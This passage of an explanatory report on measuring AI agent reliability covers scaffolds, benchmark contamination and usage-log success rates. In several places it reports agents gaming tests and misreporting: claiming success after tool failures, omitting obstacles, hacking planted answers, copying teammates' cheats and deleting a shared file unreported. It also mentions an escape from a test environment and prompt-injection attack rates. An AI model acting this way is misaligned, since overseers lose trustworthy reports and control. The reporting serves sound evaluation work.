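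OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors differently, using conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to produce errors, so the rates are much higher than in normal use and can't be added to the table above.

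### How much the scaffold contributes

A scaffold can change a score even when the model and the task stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent works out the rules of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a new adapter between the model and the test (quoted in noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's launch announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%.

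How to interpret the 36-point gap depends on what the adapter does. If the standard connection lost information that the model needed, 63% was too low and the adapter corrected a fault in the test. If the adapter added something, such as a better memory, the 99% was partly due to the adapter. In either case, comparing Astra's 99% with another model's score on the standard connection would not be a fair test of the models.

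METR tries to give each model a suitable scaffold before measuring its time horizon. It first runs a new model on a small development set of tasks and uses the results to choose among several scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a larger set of different tasks, which avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the best of several final scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

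If each model has its own scaffold, a difference between two models' horizons may partly reflect their scaffolds. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by using one scaffold for all models, but a shared scaffold may favour some models. A buyer who will use a particular commercial scaffold should test with that one.

Even a few paragraphs of instructions can have a large effect. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplace software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the agent must ask for the user's approval. The table shows the share of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks.

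| Model | Without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for the three older models but hardly changed Astra's. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy also narrowed the gap between Sol and Astra from 15.4 points to 5.0, so a test without it would exaggerate how much safer a customer would be with the newer model. However, the policy causes interruptions, because an agent that stops for approval needs someone there to give it.

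### Requests that arrive in pieces

The chat result in a comparison also depends on how the user states the request. Testers usually put everything into one message, but a sales manager is more likely to ask for last year's sales, then add that only paid invoices count, and then remember to say that returns should be excluded.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, composing database queries and solving mathematics problems, and had a simulated user reveal each instruction in pieces, one turn at a time. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, and performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

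The researchers repeated each conversation ten times to separate best-case ability from the spread between runs. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores for an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. For example, if those percentiles are 95 and 45, aptitude is 95 and unreliability is 50. Delivering the instructions in pieces lowered aptitude by only about 15% but more than doubled unreliability, so the models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but much less consistently.

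As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message. The models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop. In the longer conversations, the models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, propose a full solution too early and keep building on it even after the user gave details that contradicted it. Restating all the requirements in a final message recovered part of the loss.

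The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the loss may be smaller in current ones. A simulated user may also be less helpful than a person who notices a misunderstanding. But the experiment gives testers a reason to deliver requests the same way in every mode they compare. If the chat system gets its request in pieces and the code-execution agent gets a complete specification, part of the apparent benefit of tools will come from the specification. Tools may not prevent the loss from piecemeal requests, since a query based on an outdated version of the request will still run without errors.

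### Checks, breakdowns and side effects

Tools improve reliability most directly when they let an agent check its work. Suppose an agent's first attempt at a program is wrong 20% of the time. If its tests detect 80% of the faulty programs and it repairs half of those, its failure rate drops to 12%. The benefit depends on how well the tests detect faults and how well the agent repairs them. Each tool also adds a way to fail. If a broken tool ruined 10% of the runs that would otherwise succeed, the failure rate would rise back to about 21%.

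An agent that cannot complete a task because a tool is broken can still be useful if it reports the problem. Rabanser and colleagues measured whether agents succeeded despite temporary faults. To test what agents report when success is impossible, OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 questions that required browsing and made every call to the browsing tool return an error. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or what the model did. GPT-5.2 gave a deceptive response in 9.1% of cases, compared with 9.4% for GPT-5.1.

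The deception rate on impossible coding tasks rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 25.6% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI considers part of this arguably benign, because when the task did not match the code it had, GPT-5.2 often tried to write the whole codebase from scratch instead of falsely claiming success. OpenAI chose these tasks because they were difficult. In ordinary use, programs that monitor the model's reasoning flagged GPT-5.2 as deceptive 1.6% of the time.

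Strict formatting instructions can make such failures more common. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.2 questions about images that it had removed. The model answered anyway in 54% of cases when the format was flexible, and in 88.8% when it was strict, for example when the prompt allowed only an integer. Many scaffolds require an exact format so that other software can read the output. A developer can reduce this risk by allowing a value that means "could not complete".

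Later models improved on some of these tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, failed to acknowledge an unavailable search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Sol also misrepresented its coding work four times as often. These tests omitted the standard instructions against such behaviour that OpenAI includes in its products.

The trend then partly reversed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The sales manager, for example, might get a report based on only eleven months of data, with no note that the December file was missing.

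A model's behaviour in use may change even when its test scores do not. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model reports obstacles more carefully in tests than in use, the measured rate of omissions is too low, but the test scores do not show by how much.

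Tools also let an agent cause side effects that a chat-only system cannot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult tasks in which agents risked overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving the changes intact, but only 0.44 for doing so and also completing the task correctly. Nearly half the runs that left the changes intact therefore failed at the task, so the 0.83 alone would overstate the agent's reliability.

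An agent that reads web pages or emails can also encounter instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). In tests with 1,810 such attacks, OpenAI estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is pass@15, with a successful attack counted as a pass. An ordinary success rate is measured on harmless pages, so it does not include this risk.

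### Scoring without solving

Agents can also use tools to pass a test without doing the task. Princeton University's team found three ways that agents in its GAIA tests could access the answers.

- Each task came with a file called input.json that contained the question and, for convenience in grading, the correct answer. The team intended the agent to see only one entry, but the agent could open the folder that held the whole file. The team removed the answers.
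- Many questions came with attachments, and the location of each attachment on the disk included the words "gaia-benchmark". This told the agent which test it was taking. The team removed the name.
- Copies of GAIA exist on the open web, and in many cases the agent went straight to one of them to look up the answer. The team blocked common sites that host the test, since it could not turn off browsing altogether without making many questions impossible.

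A chat-only system could not have used any of these routes during a run, so a comparison on the original set-up would have exaggerated the benefit of tools. The fixes may be incomplete, because a model might recognise a well-known question without seeing the name of the test, and a block list blocks only the copies that the testers know about.

NIST, the US standards agency, calls this kind of cheating "solution contamination": an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

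The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If an agent honestly solves a share s of the tasks and cheats its way past the grader on a share c of the rest, then:

score = s + (1 − s) × c

An agent that honestly solves 60% of tasks and cheats successfully on a quarter of the others scores 70%. If the same model scored 50% in chat, the test would show a gain of 20 points from tools, but 10 of those points would come from cheating.

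Rates of cheating vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety test results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tests agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, measures the share of runs in each scenario that involve cheating, and averages those shares. The table shows eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
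| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These percentages cannot be put directly into the formula because Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. Deleting the file is closer to the Replit incident than to looking up an answer.

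Like average success rates, these averages can hide differences between tasks. A rate of 4% could mean that an agent always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios, or that it occasionally cheats in all of them.

Agents are more likely to cheat when they can't succeed honestly. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking test and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test software, which the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that the result is weak evidence about other kinds of task.

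An agent's instructions and its teammates' work also affect how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents that rarely did so when working alone. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A cheating rate measured on single agents may therefore be far too low for a team that shares its work, and the runs of such a team are not independent.

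Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to examine what the agent did. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs with suspicious behaviour, has several people review them, and changes the scores where necessary. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one.

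CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a similar search tool and used it on records of its own past tests. People confirmed every case of successful cheating the tool reported, but CAISI warns that it may have missed others. A score corrected this way may still be too high, and the risk is greater for an agent with search and code execution than for the same model in chat, because the agent has more ways to cheat.

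## How is the reliability of research agents measured?

A program can check most of the results discussed so far, because each task has one correct outcome. A research report contains dozens of claims, some of which may be wrong or unsupported by the sources. If testers failed every report that contained a mistake, a report with one wrong date would get the same grade as one that was wrong throughout. They therefore count individual claims, citations and omissions.

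### Claims, citations and omissions

Claim accuracy is the share of a report's claims that are true. Citation existence is the share of its citations that lead to a real page, and citation support is the share whose page backs up the claim. Coverage is the share of essential facts that the report includes.

A report can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose the sales manager's agent writes that a competitor launched a product in September and links to an article that mentions the launch but gives no date. The claim may be true and the page is real, but the citation does not support the claim. Another report might have perfect accuracy but poor coverage because it gives only the monthly totals, citing the ledger correctly each time, and never mentions the competitor.

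Small error rates add up over a long report. If a report makes 40 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. For 95% of such reports to be free of error, each claim would need a 99.87% chance of being right.

Errors in real reports are often correlated, because several claims rely on the same page. If the 40 claims come in eight groups of five, and each group is right or wrong as a whole, 0.98⁸, or 85%, of reports have no errors. The average is still 0.8 wrong claims per report, but any report with errors has at least five. If all 40 claims depend on one database export, 98% of reports have no errors and 2% are entirely wrong. Correlation also makes spot checks more effective. A reviewer who checks ten of the 40 claims at random has a 25% chance of finding a single isolated error, but a 78% chance of finding at least one of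 a group of five.

### Tracing claims to their sources

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine public search and deep research systems in August 2025. They asked each system 303 questions. Of these, 168 were leading questions on debated subjects, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and the other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

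A model split each answer into statements and marked the ones relevant to the question, while software downloaded the text of the listed sources. The researchers then built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A tick in the citation grid means that the statement cites the source. A tick in the support grid means that the source supports the statement, in the judgement of another model. Three of their measures follow from the grids:

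citation accuracy = cells ticked in both grids / cells ticked in the citation grid

citation thoroughness = cells ticked in both grids / cells ticked in the support grid

unsupported statements = relevant statements with no tick in the support grid / all relevant statements

In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer correctly cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. The table shows the results for the five deep research systems and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

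| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | One-sided answers on debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% | 94.8% |
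| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% | 80.1% |

The two GPT-5 rows suggest that the mode mattered a great deal even within one company's products. The last column crudely measures omission by counting answers that do not give at least one statement on each side. More than half of every listed system's answers were one-sided in this sense, although the deep research systems seldom gave answers that were both one-sided and very confidently worded.

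Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. A Perplexity report had about 30 statements, and the judge considered about seven of them relevant. If 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, only about one report in six had a supported relevant statement. Yet each report had about six citations, 58% of them accurate, and a citation can be accurate only if it supports its statement. Nearly all the accurate citations must therefore belong to statements the judge marked as irrelevant, so the 97.5% describes only a small part of each report. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below the figure in its table, and three different measures of GPT-5 deep research are all exactly 87.5%, an unlikely coincidence. Because of these problems, and because the products have since changed, the audit is now more useful for its method than for its ranking.

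The judging model made around 80,000 decisions about support. Two people checked 100 such cases by hand, and their labels correlated with the model's at 0.62. If the labels were evenly split and the errors went equally in both directions, the model would have agreed with them on 81% of cases. An error rate of 19% could account for much of the 21% of GPT-5's citations that the judging model rejected.

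The audit did not separately measure whether the cited sources existed. About 15% of the addresses returned an error because of a paywall or a missing page, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded these from calculations that needed the page's text. An invented address would therefore not have counted as an inaccurate citation.

### Grading a report against a rubric

Checking a report's citations can reveal claims that the sources don't support, but not omissions, such as a competitor the report should have mentioned. To measure coverage, testers need a rubric that lists what a good report should contain. A model usually grades the report against the rubric.

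*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two scores, RACE and FACT, from DeepResearch Bench, a test of 100 expert-designed tasks in 22 fields. For RACE, a model rates an agent's report against an expert's on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and adherence to instructions. For FACT, software checks whether the cited pages support the report's claims, then calculates citation accuracy and the average number of supported citations per task.

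Its successor, DeepResearch Bench II, replaces broad ratings with 9,430 specific criteria drawn from expert-written investigative articles. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. The criteria cover recall of information, analysis and presentation, and the score is the average share that a report meets. ResearchRubrics, a test of 101 questions in the version that *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses, also weights the criteria by importance and includes some with negative weights, for things a report should not do:

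score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

If the positive weights add up to 20, a report that meets criteria worth 15 but has a fault worth −3 scores 12/20, or 60%.

These scores measure a report's coverage against a flat list of criteria. *DRBench Pro* (2026) arranges the criteria in a tree, so it can score breadth and depth separately. Breadth is how many lines of enquiry a report covers, and depth is how far it follows each one. For the sales manager, a broad report would cover prices, competitors and stock shortages, while a deep one would show which regions and customers the competitor's launch affected.

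A report could meet every criterion in a rubric and still contain false claims that no criterion mentions. The *LongCat-DeepResearch* report gives RACE results but no FACT results, so it doesn't show how often the agent's citations were sound. Researchers also use rubrics to train agents, as in *Dr.Credit*, so a higher score may partly come from training on this kind of grading.

Scores on the same test may not be comparable. For RACE, the LongCat team used GPT-5.5 as the judge, while the *Dr.Credit* team had one model clean up the reports and used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. A difference between their scores could come from the judges, the cleaning or the agents. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge for ResearchRubrics, which makes those scores easier to compare, but the judge's mistakes would affect both sets of results.

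Even with better judges, experts could disagree about what the rubric should contain and how much each part should count. Suppose one report meets 90% of the criteria for information and 40% of those for analysis, while another meets 70% and 80%. An expert who gives information 70% of the weight would prefer the first report, by 75 points to 73, but one who weights the two categories equally would prefer the second, by 75 to 65. Even without assigned weights, the category with the most criteria has the most influence, because every criterion counts equally. When a test compares reports with a single expert's work, that expert's choices of what to include become part of the standard. Testers could measure this source of uncertainty by having two experts write rubrics independently and scoring the same reports with both.

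### Questions with short answers

Other tests avoid these disputes by asking questions that are hard to research but have a short, checkable answer. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) used several, including GAIA and BrowseComp. A run succeeds if its answer matches the reference answer, even if it uses another name or format.

These tests give clearer success rates but barely measure citations or coverage. *TRACE* (2026) criticises them for creating a "high-score illusion", because an agent that reasons well scores the same as one that finds the answer by chance. Among the older tests, SimpleQA leaves little room for improvement among systems that browse, with published scores above 90%. GAIA still showed differences between the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, but copies of its answers are on the web.

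Questions about the day's news avoid that problem, because nobody has published an answer key. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a model wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from new BBC articles in six languages, 2,100 in total. All the chatbots had web search on, and they answered at the same time so that none had an advantage from pages published later.

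| Chatbot | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Multiple-choice questions make these systems look better than they are. With search switched off, the systems still chose the right answer from five options 51% to 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On a separate day's questions, removing the options reduced accuracy by 11–13% for the best systems and 16–17% on average. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first by a narrow margin, but it had also written the questions, so its lead may not mean much.

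More than 70% of errors occurred because a chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. When it found the right page, it usually got the answer right. If the same is true of longer reports, errors will tend to cluster, because an agent that relies on the wrong page may take several claims from it. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages, and chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

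The chatbots were much less reliable when a question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some questions, as a user might by misremembering a story. Chatbots that had been right 88–96% of the time dropped to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A test without such questions would overestimate reliability for a sales manager who asks why sales fell in a month when they actually rose.

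### The broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists assess whole answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches and were translated where necessary. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites stopped doing so during the test.

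The assistants produced their answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. In all, 271 journalists assessed 2,709 answers to the common questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues in five areas:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, or whether the sources supported the claims
- the separation of opinion from fact
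- editorialising, where an assistant attributed a point of view to the broadcaster that was not in its reporting
- context, or whether a reader who was not an expert would get a complete picture

Of the answers evaluated, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

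| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's sourcing was far worse than the other assistants', but all four had significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of answers. A ranking based on the first column would therefore mostly reflect citation quality and would be almost no help in identifying which assistant was most often right.

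Results also varied with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Outdated information was a frequent problem. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope while also giving the date of his death. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant issue with those quotations, some of which seemed to be invented.

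The 45% is not comparable with the error rates that Suzgun and colleagues found, even though both studies concern news. Suzgun and colleagues asked for a single detail and offered five options, while the broadcasters' study assessed everything in an answer and tested older products. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want AI companies to change their use of news. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring particular products, but they could still have been strict towards AI in general. The checking process could have lowered the figure instead. Project teams checked the evidence for every significant issue, which could remove an unfair rating but would not find an error that the first journalist had missed.

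The audit was the second round of research that the BBC began with answers from December 2024. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 22 points for the improvement. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones. The EBU does not appear to have published another international round, and in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

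### Agreement between repeated reports

A manager who asks for the same report twice may get two quite different documents. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent one open-ended question about cybersecurity to Google's deep research agent ten times on the same day in April 2026. They listed the named things in each report, such as organisations, products and hacking groups, along with the addresses of the pages it cited. For each of the 45 pairs of reports, they calculated the Jaccard similarity:

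similarity = items in both reports / items in either report

The median similarity between two reports was 0.12 for the things they named and just over 0.01 for the pages they cited. A typical report named 162 things and cited 79 pages, so two such reports shared about 35 named things and one or two cited pages. Agreement was highest for countries and hacking groups, which come from short, well-known lists, and was close to zero for security products and techniques.

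The low overlap suggests that each report has low coverage. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two reports each drew 162 named things at random from one pool and shared 35, the pool would contain about 162 × 162 / 35, or 750, and each report would cover about a fifth of it. Many of those things may be unimportant, and judging that would require a rubric. Still, new names were appearing at a nearly constant rate even in the tenth report, so a user who asked once would get a small and somewhat arbitrary selection. The reports could nevertheless be accurate, since two different pages can support the same claim, but Pykälä and Kaski did not check whether the claims were true.

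This result comes from one agent and one question, and the models that extracted the names made some mistakes. The study also cannot separate differences in which pages the agent found from differences in what it wrote about them. Generating all ten reports within a short time limited the effect of changes to the web but did not rule it out.

Testers can remove those changes by giving every run the same stored pages. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues mention two tests that do this. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of 100,000 documents, and Deep Research Bench has 89 tasks and a simulated web. Like replayed tool results, stored pages make runs easier to compare but leave out the live search engines and changing pages of real use. For live tests, testers need to save the pages each run used and judge its claims by the facts on the date of the run, as the broadcasters' journalists did.

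Agents can reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated data to decide whether investment returns were predictable. For Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol and Terra, three runs on the same data all agreed in 70–85% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the data contained a real effect. Two runs disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was much less consistent. Its three runs all agreed in 45% of cases without a real effect and 15% of cases with one.

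These rates cannot be compared directly with the overlap between Google's reports, because a yes-or-no conclusion is much easier to repeat than a list of 162 names. Three yes-or-no answers chosen by coin toss would all match a quarter of the time. A company could ask for three reports and send the question to an analyst whenever their conclusions differ. This would catch some unstable conclusions, but not an error that all three took from the same misleading page.

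## What do records of real use show?

AI companies hold records of what people actually ask for. These cover far more kinds of work than any test but, unlike a test, have no criteria for success set in advance. If the sales manager asks for last year's trend, gets a table and closes the window, the transcript (the text of the exchange) does not show whether the totals matched the ledger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have still estimated success rates from real use, and the results seem to conflict. By one estimate, Claude succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 19 hours, while other figures imply that agents inside AI companies reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about ten minutes.

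### How a model rates a transcript

There are too many transcripts for people to read, and most are private, so companies have a model answer the same questions about each one. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to rate a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Both samples come from one week in November 2025. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed to do it without AI.

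Appel and colleagues checked these ratings against a human researcher's, using only a small set of chats whose users had sent feedback and so given Anthropic permission to read them. For the API they used internal and synthetic data. They concede that neither set is representative. People who send feedback may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and their chats are probably easier to rate than ordinary ones. Ratings of success matched the human ratings more closely when Claude was asked a simple question than a detailed one. The time estimates improved when Claude reasoned before answering, and in earlier work they correlated with the time people spent on software tasks. The researchers describe all the measures as "directionally accurate", meaning that a higher rating usually reflects a real difference but the number itself may be off.

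The ratings can mislead because a wrong answer that the user never noticed looks like a success, and a user who leaves without comment may have been satisfied or may have given up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did most of the work it rated, so it may have missed the same mistakes both times.

Rating errors distort a time horizon more than an average. The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct work and rejects 70% of incorrect work, so the measured success rate is 0.3 + 0.6θ, where θ is the true rate. The measured rate is therefore 50% when the true rate is only 33%. If success falls as tasks get longer, using this judge overstates the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

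### A million chats and a million API records

The table shows the averages for the two samples.

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as successful | 67% | 49% |
| Estimated time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time for a person with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of use for work | 46% | 74% |
| User hands over the task with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
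| Length of task at which success falls to 50% | 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

Success also depended on the subject. In chat, Claude rated 78% of requests about managing personal life as successful, compared with 61% of software requests. Harder requests, measured by the schooling needed to understand them, succeeded only slightly less often. The success rate was 70% for requests below high-school level and 66% for those at college level.

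The 18-point gap between chat and API does not isolate the effect of conversation. Each API record contains one request and one response, because Anthropic cannot link a request to earlier ones. When a coding agent works through the API, each of its steps may therefore become a separate record. A step that only opens a file might count as a failure because the bug is still there, or as a success even though the finished program does not run. The mix of work also differs, with computing and mathematics making up 52% of API tasks and 36% of chat tasks.

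To estimate the horizons, Appel and colleagues grouped the records by type of work, using a US government catalogue of occupational tasks. They then fitted a straight line across the types, relating success rate to average human time. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks over five hours, or about 3 points per hour, and the line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell so slowly that the researchers had to extend the line beyond the data to find where it would reach 50%.

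Small errors in the ratings can move the chat horizon a lot because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. It drops only about one percentage point per hour, from 67% for the average chat, at 3.1 hours, to 50% at 19 hours. If Claude's ratings were 5 points too generous throughout, the chat horizon would be about 14 hours instead of 19, and the API horizon about 2 hours instead of 3.5.

The API line is also above the API average. API records had an average length of 1.7 hours and a 49% success rate, but the line is at about 56% at that length. This is probably because the line weights every type of work equally, and common types, such as fixing software, succeed less often than rare ones. A line with the same slope that passed through the average would cross 50% at about an hour and a half.

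### Why the horizons are longer than METR's

In METR's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours. In its summary of the report, Anthropic suggests that horizons are longer in its own data because people split up complex tasks and correct Claude along the way, and because they choose tasks they expect Claude to complete.

Correcting mistakes along the way can make a job much more likely to succeed. As a rough calculation, suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time. Without help, it completes the job 35% of the time. If the user notices four out of five mistakes and gets them fixed before the next step, each step succeeds 98% of the time and the job 82% of the time. The 19-hour figure therefore describes a person and a model working together, and is not evidence that Claude could do a 19-hour job alone.

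This can be consistent with the experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which models did worse when a request arrived in pieces. Their simulated users only revealed further requirements, whereas real users can also point out that the model has misunderstood. Real users can also choose when to split a task, and often finish one part before asking for the next.

Users' choice of tasks can raise the recorded success rate just as much, even if no one helps the model. Suppose half of all ten-hour jobs suit the model and half don't, and it succeeds at 80% of the suitable jobs and 10% of the others. A test that sampled these jobs evenly would find a success rate of 45%. If users bring the model 90% of the suitable jobs but only 20% of the unsuitable ones, the success rate in the records will be 67%. That figure is correct for the jobs people delegate, but a manager who delegated all ten-hour jobs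 should expect a success rate of 45%.

Selection also makes it hard to compare models over time. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might show no improvement in such data, because users would give it harder versions of the same tasks. The mix of users changes too. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. At the success rates above, if a tenth of all conversations moved from software to personal matters, the average success rate would rise by 1.7 points with no change in the model.

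Some users get better results than others from the same product. In a March follow-up using February data, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference fell to about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, so part of it was due to the tasks people brought. It was about 4 points when the researchers also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

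Anthropic suggests that people learn to use Claude better with practice, but the data cannot establish this. The earliest users may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before the study. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from the day they signed up. Even if practice accounts for the whole difference, that difference is much smaller than the 17-point gap between software and personal requests.

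Anthropic had earlier estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade, assuming that every task succeeded. Multiplying the time saved on each task by its success rate lowers the estimate to 1.2 points with success rates from chat and 1.0 with those from the API. These figures may still be too high, because the calculation counts a failed task as saving no time, when a failure that nobody notices can waste more time than the task would have taken.

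### Coding agents inside OpenAI

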